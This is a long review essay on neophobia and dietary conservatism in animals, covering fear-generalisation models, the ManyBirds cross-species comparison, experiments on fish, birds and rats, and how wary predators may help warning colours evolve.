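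In mammals, learned caution depends mostly on two parts of the brain, the hippocampus and the amygdala. The hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, holds a kind of map. Some of its cells fire when a rat is in a particular place, and researchers have found similar map-like activity when the brain deals with sounds or social ranks. The amygdala attaches fear to what the map represents. Once an animal has learned to fear something, the fear spreads to similar things, which psychologists call fear generalisation. In humans, excessive generalisation is part of post-traumatic stress disorder.

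Dorfman and colleagues compare an animal's fears to raindrops on sand. The sand is everything the animal might meet, and each wet patch is a set of things that would frighten it. The animal is born with large patches because innate fears are imprecise. Safe experience shrinks them, and harmful experience enlarges existing ones or adds new ones. The animal shows neophobia if a new thing falls on a wet patch.

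In the model, the differences between animals come from four factors.

| Factor | Source | Effect on neophobia |
|---|---|---|
| Number and severity of past bad experiences | Learned | Increases it, by adding and enlarging fears |
| Capacity to learn fears and generalise them | Inherited | Increases it if the animal generalises widely |
| Number and strength of innate fears | Inherited | Increases it from birth |
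| Good experience with frightening things | Learned | Reduces it, by shrinking fears |

Good experience works through extinction, in which an animal learns to suppress a fear. The original fear remains in memory and competes with the new learning, so a fear that seems to have gone can return. This would explain why the guppies' neophobia came back after one mild threat.

Some evidence suggests that simpler brains can also carry a fear over to altered situations. In an experiment that Dorfman and colleagues cite, fruit flies learned to avoid a pattern paired with dangerous heat. When the researchers changed the background colour, normal flies still avoided the pattern, but flies without mushroom bodies, a part of the insect brain important for learning, did not. The experiment shows how a learned fear survives a change of setting, but not that the same thing happens when a fly meets something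 it has no reason to link with harm.

### The experiment that would separate the four factors

Birds in cities and at the edge of a spreading invasion are often less neophobic than others of their species. They may have inherited weaker fears, or they may have had fewer bad experiences. Dorfman and colleagues propose a sequence of tests to find out which.

Researchers would first raise animals from two populations, say one urban and one rural, in the laboratory without frightening them. If the urban animals were still less neophobic, the populations would differ in their innate fears. If the two groups were alike, the researchers would expose both to something unpleasant. If only the rural animals then became more neophobic, the populations would differ in their capacity to learn or generalise fear. If both became equally neophobic, the difference in the wild would come from experience. To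 find out whether that experience was bad or good, the researchers would catch wild animals and test how readily they lose a fear. Dorfman and colleagues take a difference at this stage to mean that one population has had more bad experiences, and no difference to mean that one has had more good ones.

This last step is the weakest, because populations might also inherit differences in how readily they lose fears. The first step has a practical problem too. The cichlids exposed as eggs were still wary three weeks later, so animals that hatch in a laboratory from eggs laid in the wild may still be affected by danger from before they hatched. Researchers could reduce this problem by breeding both populations in captivity for a generation and testing the offspring.

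A larger difficulty is that the sequence separates inherited from learned differences but relies on the assumption that anything inherited and present without bad experience must be a set of specific innate fears. Dorfman and colleagues therefore conclude from the inborn boldness of domesticated rats and birds that selection has weakened innate fears. Weakening an inherited dislike of novelty in general would produce the same boldness.

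### Whether novelty itself is aversive

The rival view is older and is built into the strict definition of neophobia, which holds that an animal can avoid a thing solely because it is unlike anything in its past. Greggor and colleagues describe neophobia as fear that arises when an animal assesses something new, which is compatible with either view. The two views disagree about whether unfamiliarity itself makes an animal more cautious in that assessment, or whether only resemblance to something harmful does.

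The best evidence for Dorfman and colleagues' view is the behaviour of the low-risk animals. Cichlids and zebrafish from safe tanks showed no fear of a new odour, though they should have shown some if novelty were aversive in itself. Novelty can also hardly explain why an animal fears one new thing more than another equally new one. However, the evidence from odours may not apply to places. Low-risk zebrafish also stayed nearer the bottom of the new tank at first and rose later, perhaps because the tank itself made them a little wary, though the handling may also have upset them.

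The alarm-cue experiments are harder to explain by resemblance. The only frightening thing the cichlids had met was either the smell of injured cichlids or a model bird. Those that had smelled injured fish later avoided unfamiliar sights, and those that had seen the bird avoided unfamiliar smells. If an unfamiliar sight counts as similar to the smell of an injured fish, almost anything counts as similar to anything else, and resemblance no longer predicts which new things an animal will fear. A simpler explanation for such broad avoidance is that the fish had raised their estimate of how often unfamiliar things are dangerous.

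Young birds are a further problem for the model. In the model, innate fears begin broad and shrink with safe experience, so an animal with an easy life should become less neophobic as it grows. Many songbirds and ravens instead become more neophobic, including hand-raised birds that nobody deliberately frightened. The model could allow for innate fears that appear only at a certain age, but the change would then come from maturation rather than experience, which is the model's main explanation for how cautious an animal is.

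To test the two views, researchers could expose fish to alarm cues for several days, then offer them new odours ranging from chemically close to the alarm cue to very unlike it. If the fish are generalising a fear, their reaction should weaken steadily as the odours become less like the alarm cue. If novelty itself frightens them, the odours least like anything they know should cause at least as much fear as the rest.

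Dorfman and colleagues offer another test of their model against the view that caution follows danger. Many small nocturnal mammals face more risk under a full moon, so the danger view suggests that they should then be warier of a new object. The model predicts no difference, as long as the animal's innate fears, learning capacity, recent experience and motivation are all the same. That condition is hard to meet in the wild. Four days of alarm cues were enough to change a cichlid's behaviour, and several bright nights with more attacks might change a mouse's too. The test would need captive mice that had never been attacked on a bright night, with a lamp in place of the moon.

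## Whether danger or specialisation predicts caution across species

A few days of danger can make a cichlid warier than its siblings, but species also differ in wariness when they live under similar conditions. For decades, most biologists tested Greenberg's hypothesis and the Dangerous Niche Hypothesis on two species at a time. These comparisons are weak evidence because two species differ in dozens of ways, any of which might explain why one is warier. Separating the effects of diet from those of migration, body size and ancestry requires giving many species the same test.

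### The ManyBirds comparison

In October 2025 Miller and colleagues published by far the largest comparison of this kind. After an open call from the ManyBirds Project, 129 collaborators at 77 institutions in 24 countries contributed novel object tests on 1,439 birds. The birds belonged to 136 species from 25 orders, broad groups such as parrots or penguins. The researchers also described each species by eight characteristics, such as diet breadth, which is the number of food categories, out of seven, that the species eats in the wild.

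They then used a statistical model to estimate how much the delay changes with each characteristic when the others stay the same. Ten wary parrot species may have inherited their caution from one ancestor rather than each developing it in response to its way of life. The model accounts for this by assuming that close relatives tend to have similar delays, and it does the same for birds from the same study site. For each characteristic, it gives a best estimate and a 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right.

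| Characteristic | Change in neophobia score, in seconds | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional food category | −62 | −109 to −13 |
| Resident rather than migratory | −136 | −275 to −6 |
| Nomadic rather than migratory | −164 | −539 to 226 |
| Each additional type of habitat | −4 | −42 to 39 |
| Thrives in human-modified habitat | +97 | −12 to 211 |
| Greater body mass (logarithmic scale) | −5 | −67 to 51 |
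| Domesticated | +12 | −207 to 231 |

The diet result agrees with Greenberg's hypothesis. The model predicts that a species that eats five categories of food would delay about 250 seconds less than one that eats a single category. The migration result agrees with the Dangerous Niche Hypothesis, and being migratory adds about as much delay as eating two fewer categories of food. Both hypotheses could therefore be partly right.

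The evidence for diet is stronger than the evidence for migration, whose interval only just excludes zero. If none of the eight characteristics mattered, there would still be about a one in three chance that at least one would look as convincing as migration does, and about a 6% chance that at least one would look as convincing as diet does. The researchers predicted both results and published an analysis plan in January 2022, but they finalised the list of characteristics only when they knew which species they had. Both results held when they left out the seven domesticated species.

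The diet result also depends on species that eat between one and five categories of food. Only three species eat more (the red-crowned crane, the greater rhea and the European starling), and two of them were very neophobic. A count of food categories is also a crude measure of specialisation because it ignores how a bird gets its food. Flamingos, which the University of Exeter lists among the most neophobic species in the study, use a highly specialised bill to strain small plants and animals from water.

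### Where the analyses disagree

The researchers also analysed the birds' times in both trials, rather than the difference between them. The result for diet was similar. The object delayed the birds by about 30 seconds less for each additional food category in the diet, with an interval from 15 to 44 seconds.

The migration result was weaker. Migrants took about 104 seconds longer than residents to reach the plain bowl. The object widened the gap by 45 seconds, but the interval for that estimate includes zero. The other analysis estimated this extra delay at 136 seconds. Migrants' slowness at the plain bowl is not neophobia, and it suggests that they differ from residents in more than their response to novelty.

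The article's text and its table of estimates contradict each other on two other characteristics, habitat specialisation and domestication. According to the text, habitat specialists were more neophobic than generalists in this second analysis, and wild species more than domesticated ones. In the table, however, the object added about 12 seconds more delay for each additional type of habitat, and 125 seconds more for domesticated species. One version must be wrong, perhaps because of a labelling error. The analysis of difference scores found no clear effect of either characteristic, so neither should count as support for a hypothesis.

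Neither thriving in human-modified habitats nor body mass had a clear effect on neophobia. On Greenberg's view, species that thrive in these habitats should be less neophobic because they keep taking up new foods and places. They made up 63% of the sample, yet the estimate points towards *more* neophobia. Body mass made almost no difference. The danger view and life history theory make opposite predictions about size, so either both are wrong or the two effects cancel out.

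### How much of the variation lies between species

Miller and colleagues also measured repeatability, the share of variation in a measurement that comes from lasting differences between individuals or between species. For individual birds, it was 0.52 for the time taken to touch food beside a new object (interval 0.48 to 0.56) and 0.43 for the plain bowl (0.38 to 0.48). The rounds of testing were only about two weeks apart, so these figures don't show whether birds stay consistent over a lifetime.

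Differences between bird species accounted for about 40% of the variation in neophobia scores (repeatability 0.39, interval 0.31 to 0.46). The other 60% or so was within species, so even a perfect theory of why species differ would leave most of the variation unexplained.

When the researchers included the ecological characteristics in the calculation, the repeatability of individual birds was 0.61 for times beside the object but only 0.27 for the neophobia score. One reason is probably that some birds are slow to approach any food, and the subtraction removes this consistent slowness. Another is that the difference between two noisy measurements is noisier than either.

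### Why migration is a poor measure of danger

The ManyBirds Project used migration as a proxy instead of measuring danger directly. The researchers did not count predators or estimate how often unfamiliar objects harm wild birds of each species.

But migration also changes what a bird can gain. Suppose a resident and a migrant find the same new food source, which is equally likely to harm either. The resident might use it 50 times, while the migrant will leave after ten visits. With the earlier figures, a gain of 1 per visit and a loss of 50, trying the food is worthwhile for the resident up to a 50% probability of harm. For the migrant it is worthwhile only up to 17%, so the migrant should be warier.

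Migrants may also be less flexible in general, as Morelli, Benedetti and Blumstein (2022) concluded in *Resident birds are more behaviourally plastic than migrants*. Mettke-Hofmann, Wink and colleagues (2012) studied ten parrot species in *Residency and a broad feeding spectrum are related to extensive spatial exploration* and found that nomadic species explored new aviaries less than residents did, and started later. The extra delay of migratory birds could therefore be part of a broader reluctance to explore, which danger may or may not cause.

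### What follows from testing captive birds

About 90% of the ManyBirds birds lived in zoos and laboratories, and only 13 of the 136 species were tested in the field. Specialists may be warier only because they meet fewer new things in the wild, but specialists in a zoo see about as many strange buckets, visitors and vehicles as generalists there do, so a difference in caution that persists in zoos is more likely to be inherited. This argument is not conclusive, because the researchers lacked reliable rearing histories for 694 of the birds, and some had been caught in the wild.

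Captivity also biases the test against the danger view in another way. Like cichlids and zebrafish, birds from dangerous habitats may have evolved to become wary quickly when danger appears, instead of being wary all the time. If so, a zoo bird that has never met a hawk would look bold however dangerous its ancestors' habitat was.

Captivity also affects species differently. Some remain chronically stressed even when raised by people, and a stressed bird may be slow to feed for reasons unrelated to its diet or migration.

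### Parrots and crows

Before ManyBirds, the broadest comparison was a 2002 study in which Claudia Mettke-Hofmann and colleagues tested 61 species of parrot. Species that eat insects were more neophobic than species that eat plants, and the researchers suggested this was because insects are more likely to be toxic. That would support the danger view, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the result, and many leaves are toxic too. The samples were small, with a median of 2.5 birds per species, and the number of companions present varied from test to test.

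Miller, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Socio-ecological correlates of neophobia in corvids*, tested 241 birds of ten species from the crow family. Each bird encountered three objects over six to eight weeks, and birds of nine species also encountered jelly of unfamiliar colours and flavours. Neophobia towards objects was lower in species that use cities, in species that live in family groups rather than territorial pairs, and in species that form large flocks. Living on an island and hunting live animals made no detectable difference.

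The crow study gives little support to Greenberg's hypothesis. Most of these species have similarly broad diets, so diet breadth could not be tested. The closest to specialists were birds that store large amounts of one kind of food in certain seasons, such as Clark's nutcracker, and these were *less* neophobic than the others. Common ravens, which are generalists, were among the most neophobic.

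All of this evidence is fragile because the characteristics differ only between species, and there were only ten species. Testing more birds of each species would not help. The result for family groups, for instance, depends on just three species, the New Caledonian crow, the pinyon jay and the azure-winged magpie. Most species also lived in a single laboratory, so a difference between species could be a difference between laboratories. Pinyon jays' times did differ between two laboratories that kept them. The effect of flock size also reversed when the new item was jelly, with species from small flocks less neophobic.

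ManyBirds separately checks the result for cities, because it left out the earlier corvid data, which came from shorter trials. In a much larger sample, it found no sign that species associated with people are less neophobic.

### Migratory and resident blackbirds

Mettke-Hofmann and colleagues tested six species of New World blackbird in the wild in California and Mississippi. Two of the species had a separate population in each state, giving eight populations to compare. The researchers fed mixed flocks on a plot 1.5 metres square until the birds came regularly. They then counted the birds for an hour, placed four identical objects, such as red plastic pyramids or metallic garlands, around the plot for an hour, and counted for another hour after removing them. The birds returned in the third hour, so they had not left just because they had eaten enough.

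With objects present, the number of birds feeding fell to less than a tenth of normal in migratory populations, but no lower than about half in resident ones. Migrants also cut the time they spent on the plot by at least 74%, compared with 14% for residents. Populations that mixed migrants and residents were in between.

The most useful comparison is between populations of Brewer's blackbird, because it holds the species constant. Migrants wintering in Mississippi were much more neophobic than residents in California. But the two groups also differed in location, and both of the study's fully resident populations lived in California. Within Mississippi, the link between migration and feeding time remained, though the link with the number of birds fell just short of statistical significance.

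The overall fit was also inflated. The researchers tested seven possible explanations, alone and in pairs, and chose the best fitting of the 28 combinations. Migration and the number of birds present explained 97% of the variation in feeding time, but with only eight populations, the best of 28 combinations will often fit well by luck. The size of the difference between migrants and residents is more persuasive than that percentage. Some independent support comes from an earlier experiment on hand-raised warblers, in which the migratory garden warbler hesitated longer beside a new object than the resident Sardinian warbler. None of these birds had ever migrated or lived in the wild, so at least part of that difference was probably inherited.

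The blackbird results on diet contradict those of ManyBirds. Fewer birds returned to the plot in species with broad diets than in those with narrow ones. Mettke-Hofmann and colleagues took this as support for the Dangerous Niche Hypothesis, reasoning that a bird that eats many things meets more harmful ones. They had expected persecution by people to be the reason, but persecution was associated with the number of habitats a species used, not with the breadth of its diet. The population with the broadest diet, the rusty blackbird, was also one of only two fully migratory ones, so the study could not separate the effects of diet and migration very well.

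The pattern also reversed among Greenberg's hand-raised sparrows, and among ducks in an experiment that controlled how the birds grew up. In both cases, generalists were more neophobic than specialists. A trend across 25 orders need not hold within one family, just as large dogs die younger than small ones even though heavier mammal species live longer. The diet effect may reflect old differences between major groups of birds and have little to do with Greenberg's mechanism, in which wariness keeps close relatives on different diets.

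### Raising the danger directly

Experiments can change the danger directly instead of relying on substitutes such as migration. *Patterns of predator neophobia* (Crane and Ferrari, 2017) is a meta-analysis that estimates average effects across many experiments. Exposure to predation risk made animals more neophobic, but so did every other kind of treatment, including social isolation. Brain lesions had a stronger effect than predation risk or social isolation.

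This is good evidence that danger can cause neophobia, and also that a neophobic animal need not have come from a dangerous place. But it only covers how individual animals respond to a treatment, and a species could respond strongly to danger in an experiment without being warier than its relatives in ordinary life.

### Wild and domesticated animals

*Species Specific Behavioural Patterns (Digging and Swimming) and Reaction to Novel Objects* (Stryjek, Modlińska and Pisula, 2012) compared Wistar rats, a common laboratory strain, with a captive line that had recently come from the wild. The wild-type rats were highly neophobic and seldom entered traps, while the Wistar rats were less neophobic and were trapped more often. Unlike in most novel object tests, the object was a danger to the animals, and caution protected them from it.

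ManyBirds was much less suited to this question because its seven domesticated species differ from the other 129 in many ways besides domestication. Its wide interval for the effect of domestication therefore does little to weaken the rat evidence. Neither study shows whether protection from danger or breeding for calmness caused the difference in caution.

### Cities and invasion fronts

Common mynas in cities approach new foods more readily than mynas in the country. In 2016 Alison Greggor and colleagues reported that wild birds of 12 species approached litter sooner in cities. The litter result may not concern novelty, since city crows are already familiar with crisp packets and country crows are not.

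City birds could have become less neophobic because bold species were the ones that settled in cities, or because species of every kind became bolder after they arrived. The ManyBirds result counts against the first explanation, at least for wariness of objects. The second is compatible with both learning and natural selection. Dorfman and colleagues point to evidence for selection in work by the biologist Anders Møller, who found that city birds vary less than country birds in how close they let a person come before flying away, as expected if only the bolder birds had managed to live in cities.

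Comparing city birds with birds elsewhere gives little support to either hypothesis. Cities offer plenty of new food, so a bird that avoids new things loses more there. Cities may also have fewer predators, although biologists are still unsure of the true risk.

Invasion fronts are a better test, because animals at the edge of a spreading population know least about local dangers. Birds at the front are usually less neophobic than birds in the original population, although the danger view would seem to predict more caution. These birds may face less danger than it seems, or only the boldest may have travelled that far. Another explanation, from the sampling view, is that a newcomer gains more from each trial than a bird that already knows the area, because it has few good foods to fall back on and can use whatever it discovers for the rest of its life.

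### Rats that were not afraid of new food

If people's attempts to poison rats made them wary, rats that nobody has tried to poison should be bolder. Rats on Hawea Island in New Zealand had lived without people for more than a century, and the researchers who exterminated them saw no reluctance to take new bait. But the researchers recorded only whether the bait disappeared, so they could have missed a brief hesitation.

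In *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment*, Modlinska and Stryjek (2016) filmed rats on a farm outside Warsaw, where about 50 lived on fruit, grain, compost, and horse and dog food. The owner often moved the hay and furniture, and nobody had tried to reduce the colony for four years. For 46 days in winter, they put familiar pellets in two compartments of a box. At intervals they coated the pellets in one compartment with a new spice, such as cocoa, cardamom or curry, for five days at a time.

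The rats often approached the spiced pellets, sniffed them and left, and on the first day they took longer to pick them up. By the third day they were as quick as they had been with plain pellets, and on 23 of the 25 days with spiced food they took every pellet. Modlinska and Stryjek concluded that the rats had reacted to a new object but showed no food neophobia, and suggested that constant change had accustomed them to new foods.

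The evidence does not establish this. The rats carried all the pellets out of the box before eating, so the cameras could not show whether they nibbled them cautiously in the nest. The study also had no colony in a stable habitat for comparison. The farm was both changeable and free of poison, and either could have made the rats bold.

Dorfman and colleagues instead suggest that the rats wanted the food enough to overcome their fear. The average temperature in the pen was 4°C, and 50 rats were competing for 30 pellets. Stryjek, Mioduszewska and colleagues (2018), in *Wild Norway Rats Do Not Avoid Predator Scents When Collecting Food*, make this more plausible. They put nine predator odours beside food in a pen that wild rats knew well, and the rats collected the food anyway. If rats in a familiar pen do not avoid the smell of a predator, their willingness to take a pellet that smells of curry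 is weak evidence of how much they fear new food.

### The evidence side by side

| Condition | Effect on neophobia | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recent danger, added by experimenters | Increases it | Strong, though some species do not respond |
| Migration | Increases it | Moderate, but migration is not a measure of danger |
| Narrow diet | Increases it across birds, reduces it among blackbirds | Moderate across birds, contradictory among close relatives |
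| Insect diet, in parrots | Increases it | Weak, with few birds per species |
| Species' use of cities or other human-modified land | No clear effect across birds, reduces it among corvids | Weak |
| City or invasion-front population, compared with others of the species | Usually reduces it | Moderate, with the cause unknown |
| Domestication | Reduces it | Fairly strong for rats, with the cause unknown |
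| Large body | No clear effect | Moderate, though opposite effects may cancel out |
| Changeable habitat without poison, in rats | Brief hesitation only | Weak, with no comparison colony |

### A study that would separate the two hypotheses

A decisive study would choose species by their diet and the danger they face, rather than use whichever species zoos happen to keep. It would need all four combinations of broad or narrow diet and high or low danger, each represented by species from many separate families. With only one species per combination, any difference could again have dozens of causes.

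Researchers would have to measure danger in the wild before testing any bird. The Dangerous Niche Hypothesis concerns harm from *unfamiliar* things, so counting predators would not be enough. A better measure would be how often marked birds die or fall ill after meeting new foods, traps or recently arrived predators. This would be slow, which is probably why biologists have used migration instead.

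They would then breed each species in captivity for a generation and raise the young in the same conditions, except that half of each brood would sometimes hear alarm calls or see a model hawk. Later they would give every bird the novel object test with many different objects. If the danger view is right, species from dangerous places should be more neophobic whatever their diet, either from the start or after a little experience of danger. If Greenberg's pattern is right, specialists should be more neophobic however dangerous their habitat is.

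Even that result would not show that wariness keeps birds specialised, which would still require making wary adults bolder and following their diets.

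## Whether wariness of novelty is one trait

Researchers comparing species usually treat neophobia as a single quantity and measure it as a delay of seconds or minutes. But some animals refuse a new food for much longer. The zoologist David Kelly recorded a wild blackbird that still had not accepted one after more than two years. If this refusal is just a stronger form of the same hesitation, the animals that hesitate longest in a novel object test should also be the slowest to change their diet. If it is a separate trait, the test could miss the type of caution that makes animals lose out on the most food.

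### Hesitation and refusal

In 1999 Kelly and Nicola Marples argued, from their work on wild birds, that hesitation and refusal are separate processes. They described four stages in accepting a new food, which Preston (2023), in *Dietary Conservatism*, summarises:

1. The bird looks at the food but does not touch it.
2. It handles and tastes the food, and occasionally eats some.
3. It eats the food regularly, but only after finishing the familiar food.
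4. It eats the new food as readily as the familiar one.

Only the first stage is neophobia, and it is usually brief. Adventurous eaters pass through the other three almost at once, while conservative eaters may take weeks or months. The second stage resembles the small first meals of wild rats. Rats that suffer no ill effects soon eat more, but a conservative bird can keep avoiding a food it has tasted safely.

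Earlier experiments had shown how much individuals differ. In 1995 Marples and Paul Brakefield reported that some captive Japanese quail consistently ate a new insect within seconds, while others still refused it after 45 minutes of exposure over several trials. They bred adventurous and conservative lines in three generations, so at least part of the difference is inherited. Among wild blackbirds and robins, some accepted a new food after one exposure and others only after months.

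A single fear that faded at a different rate in each bird would also end within minutes in some birds and after months in others, so a difference in duration does not establish two processes. A factor that affects refusal but not hesitation would be better evidence of two.

McMahon, Marples and colleagues (2024), in *Social network centrality predicts dietary decisions in a wild bird population*, studied great tits in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, where most of the birds wear electronic tags. For 12 days they recorded which birds flocked together at two feeding sites, and used this to calculate how strongly each bird was connected to the others. They then put out two feeders at each site, one with the usual peanut granules and one with granules dyed red or green. After four days they changed the dye colour and continued for another four days.

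Most birds hesitated only briefly. Of the tagged birds present, 92% used the new feeder, and 95% of those did so on the first day. Birds with stronger social connections made a larger share of their visits to the new food, even when the researchers counted only visits after a bird first tried it. But social connections did not predict whether a bird went straight to the new food or how soon it tried it.

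Two separate processes would produce this pattern, but the estimates for hesitation were imprecise. In both trials, the margin of error allowed for a link between being well connected and going straight to the new food that was as strong as the link with later use, so well-connected birds may also hesitate less.

An experiment on domestic chicks suggests that initial hesitation toward new food and longer-lasting wariness of it are related. In 2007 Marples and colleagues found that a single distasteful item of a familiar colour revived both responses to food of that colour. One process would explain this, although a bad taste might also trigger two separate processes at once.

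### Attachment to familiar food

Conservative animals may be attached to familiar things rather than averse to new ones. Preston studied this by feeding brown-dyed water fleas to three-spined sticklebacks, a small fish, for one, four, seven or ten days. He then offered each fish ten brown and ten green fleas a day for five days and recorded the order in which it ate them. Of 60 fish, 35 completed the experiment.

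Conservative fish that had eaten brown fleas on only one day preferred them for the first two days of testing, and those with more experience preferred them for at least four days. Adventurous fish also preferred brown fleas on the first day of testing but soon lost the preference, even after eating brown fleas for ten days beforehand.

Preston also gave wild robins pastry baits in a range of colours. Conservative and adventurous robins treated the same colours as new, and making a new colour even less like the familiar one had no further effect. He concluded that the two types see novelty in much the same way and differ mainly in how strongly they prefer familiar food. If so, dietary conservatism may not be a form of neophobia, because neophobia is a response to the new food itself.

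A choice between two foods cannot show whether an animal is attached to one or averse to the other. A fish that eats brown fleas first may like brown fleas or be wary of green ones. Offering the green fleas alone would help, since a fish that was merely attached to brown fleas should then eat the green ones readily.

In another experiment, hunger made both types of stickleback favour familiar food more strongly. This need not contradict the berry rule, under which a hungry animal should accept more risk, because the rule depends on how much better the new food is than the alternative, and these fish had equally nourishing familiar food. Preston suggests that the hungry fish became more cautious because a harmful meal does more damage to an animal already under stress.

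### Telling conservative eaters from adventurous ones

Biologists mainly use two tests to sort individuals. In a latency test, they offer equal amounts of familiar and new food and record how long the animal takes to eat a set number of new items, usually three. Animals that do not reach that number within the time limit count as conservative.

An evolution test imitates natural selection on a population of prey. The researchers might offer 19 familiar items and one of a new colour, let the animal eat half, then serve another 20 in the same proportions as the survivors. If the animal avoids the new colour whenever it can, the number of new items doubles from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the sixth serving is all the new colour. An animal counts as conservative if the new colour takes over and adventurous if it dies out.

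Preston's review of these tests found both types in every vertebrate population that researchers had examined, but in very different proportions.

| Animal | Conservative individuals | Share | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mollies (tropical fish) | 4 of 80 | 5% | Evolution |
| Guppies | 9 of 86 | 10% | Evolution |
| Mice | 6 of 40 | 15% | Latency |
| Common frogs | 3 of 19 | 16% | Evolution |
| Great tits | 4 of 17 | 24% | Evolution |
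| Three-spined sticklebacks | 17 of 52 | 33% | Evolution |
| Smooth newts | 7 of 15 | 47% | Evolution |
| European robins | 8 of 10 | 80% | Evolution |
| Blue tits | 9 of 11 | 82% | Latency |

Among 42 insects and spiders, only one, a ladybird larva, behaved conservatively. *Individual Variation in Dietary Wariness Is Predicted by Head Color* (2021), a study of Gouldian finches, cites 30–50% as the share of conservative individuals in many populations, and Preston elsewhere gives 25–30% as typical. Neither range fits the table well.

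Some of the spread probably comes from the tests. Latency tests often give an animal less than ten minutes with the new food, so they can count a merely slow animal as conservative. Evolution tests can count a conservative animal as adventurous, because when there is only one new item, sampling it once drives the new colour extinct. Preston suspects that the tests on mollies and guppies missed conservative fish for a related reason. If fish can eat everything in a serving, one that finishes the familiar food and then takes the new item also counts as adventurous.

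Preston's criteria for conservatism differed between his own experiments. A stickleback that ate every brown flea before touching a green one got the highest possible score for conservatism, even if it then ate all the green ones. But when he sorted 15 robins at Dublin Zoo, he classed birds as adventurous if they ate the new food only after finishing the familiar food. The birds he classed as conservative were still at the first of the four stages, which Marples and Kelly define as neophobia. Four days is a long time for neophobia to last, but we cannot tell from the classification whether these robins had got past it.

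Researchers are also unsure whether animals fall into two types or along a continuous range. Short tests with a time limit have produced two groups, while longer ones have shown a continuous range of delays. Preston sorted his sticklebacks with a statistical procedure that divides animals into two groups whether or not the data contain two. Marples and Brakefield thought a single gene might control the difference in quail, which would favour two types. But breeders can also produce contrasting lines from a trait that varies continuously, as they have with size in dogs.

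### What refusal does for new kinds of prey

A predator that ignores new food gives new kinds of prey a chance to spread. This may help explain the evolution of warning colours (aposematism). Bright colours protect a toxic insect once predators have learned to avoid them, but the first bright mutant is easy to see and no predator has learned to avoid it yet. It might survive if some predators left it alone because it was new.

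In *Dietary conservatism may facilitate the initial evolution of aposematism*, Thomas, Marples and colleagues (2003) ran evolution tests with ten wild-caught robins and pastry prey. Each of 40 prey populations began with one item of a new colour among 20. The new colour took over in 14 populations, most often when it was red or yellow, the classic warning colours, and twice each when it was green or blue.

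If a bird ate at random, each of the 20 original items would be equally likely to end up filling the population with its copies, so the new colour would take over in about two populations out of 40. It actually took over in 14, and significantly faster than chance could explain.

Thomas, King and colleagues (2010), in *The response of fish to novel prey*, found a similar effect in sticklebacks. The new colour rose from 5% to 100% in 33% of the prey populations and died out in the rest. Predators sometimes concentrate on the most common prey, which would also protect a rare new form, but this protection should end once the form becomes common. For the new colour to take over completely, predators must keep avoiding it even when most of the food has it. In their simulations, dietary conservatism also explained the results better than chance or a preference for common prey.

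In these experiments, a single predator usually controlled the fate of a whole prey population. In the wild, conservative and adventurous predators may hunt the same insects. Suppose a share *d* of the predators never eats the new form, while the others eat whatever they find and find the bright new form *k* times as often as the old one. While the new form is rare, it survives better than the old one only if

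(1 − d) × k < 1.

If half the predators are conservative, the new form can be up to twice as easy to find as the old one and still do better. If only a quarter are, the limit is about 1.3 times. Only four of the 17 great tits that Marples and Johanna Mappes tested in 2011 were conservative. By this rule, a bright new form twice as easy to find would do worse than the old one among such predators.

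In *Can dietary conservatism explain the primary evolution of aposematism?*, Lee, Marples and Speed (2010) simulated bright forms arising in populations of toxic but camouflaged prey, with predators that varied in how conservative they were. Dietary conservatism could explain the evolution of warning colours in favourable conditions, such as a habitat with plenty of palatable prey. Variation among the predators and longer predator lives made this much less likely, presumably because less conservative predators still attack the bright form and long-lived ones have time to get used to it. The bright form could also persist for long periods alongside the camouflaged one without replacing it.

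Preston proposes comparing the variety of prey in the territories of conservative and adventurous predators. If conservative predators help new prey forms survive in the wild, their territories should contain more of those forms.

### Why both types persist

Conservative eaters give up good food that their adventurous neighbours eat, so we might expect natural selection to remove them. Preston concludes that either each type does better when it is rare or the difference between them has little effect on survival and reproduction.

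Conservatism may protect animals from poison. Loys Richards and colleagues tested this in 2014 by comparing tropical fish with sticklebacks, assuming that toxic prey are more common in the tropics. They expected more conservative individuals among the tropical fish but found fewer. However, Preston found no good evidence for that assumption, the tropical fish came from commercial suppliers, and the method may have missed conservative fish. The danger of poisoning alone also wouldn't explain why conservative and less conservative animals live in the same place.

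Conservative animals may instead be better at finding or handling familiar food. McMahon's finding that both types of bird ate only familiar food when a model predator was nearby and they needed to feed quickly supports this, but the birds may have been avoiding an additional risk rather than saving time.

Preston tested the idea directly with the Dublin Zoo robins. He trained them on green or yellow pastry balls, then mixed the balls with painted putty fakes and measured how quickly each bird ate six real ones and how many fakes it tried. Conservative and adventurous robins did not differ significantly on either measure. But the test was too easy to show much difference in skill, because the robins soon learned to ignore the fakes.

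Even a small advantage in handling familiar food could keep both conservative and adventurous birds in a population. Suppose a wood has 100 birds, with enough familiar food for 60 and enough new food for 40. While fewer than 60 birds are conservative, the adventurous ones can divide themselves between the two foods so that every bird gets enough, and the conservative ones lose nothing by refusing new food. A slight advantage in handling familiar food would then make conservative birds more common. If more than 60 were conservative, they would crowd the familiar food while new food went to waste, and adventurous birds would do better. The population would settle near 60% conservative. Researchers could test for this balance by changing the proportions of the two types in captive flocks and measuring how well each type feeds.

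Competition can also change how an individual behaves. McMahon and Marples found that most wild-caught blue tits refused new food when alone but soon ate it when a second bird was present. Preston describes this result as an increase in conservatism in one chapter and a decrease in another, but McMahon and colleagues' later account describes a decrease. If company can end a bird's refusal within an experiment, its conservatism depends partly on the situation.

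McMahon and colleagues suggest that competition also explains the Wytham result, because well-connected great tits have more rivals and gain more from a broader diet. But flock size and the number of birds a great tit fed with are more direct measures of its rivals, and neither predicted its use of new food. Well-connected birds may instead have seen more of their companions eating the new food. Conservative chicks are more willing to eat new food after watching others eat it.

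In some species, the types may have different ways of life. Gouldian finches live in Australia and eat almost nothing but grass seeds. In the wild, about 70% have black heads and about 30% have red heads. In *Individual Variation in Dietary Wariness Is Predicted by Head Color*, researchers offered 31 captive finches their usual seed and the same seed dyed green or, in a second experiment, red. The finches took about six minutes on average to start eating the usual seed and two hours to start on the dyed seed, with no clear difference between head colours. Over the next five days, red-headed birds began visiting the dyed seed as often as the usual seed, while black-headed birds kept favouring the usual seed.

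Here too, head color predicted whether birds refused the food but not how long they first hesitated. Red-headed finches also enter unfamiliar habitats more readily, which would suit birds that move around, whereas black-headed birds' habits would suit a life in one place. This links the two kinds of eater to two ways of life, but it doesn't explain why both ways of life persist.

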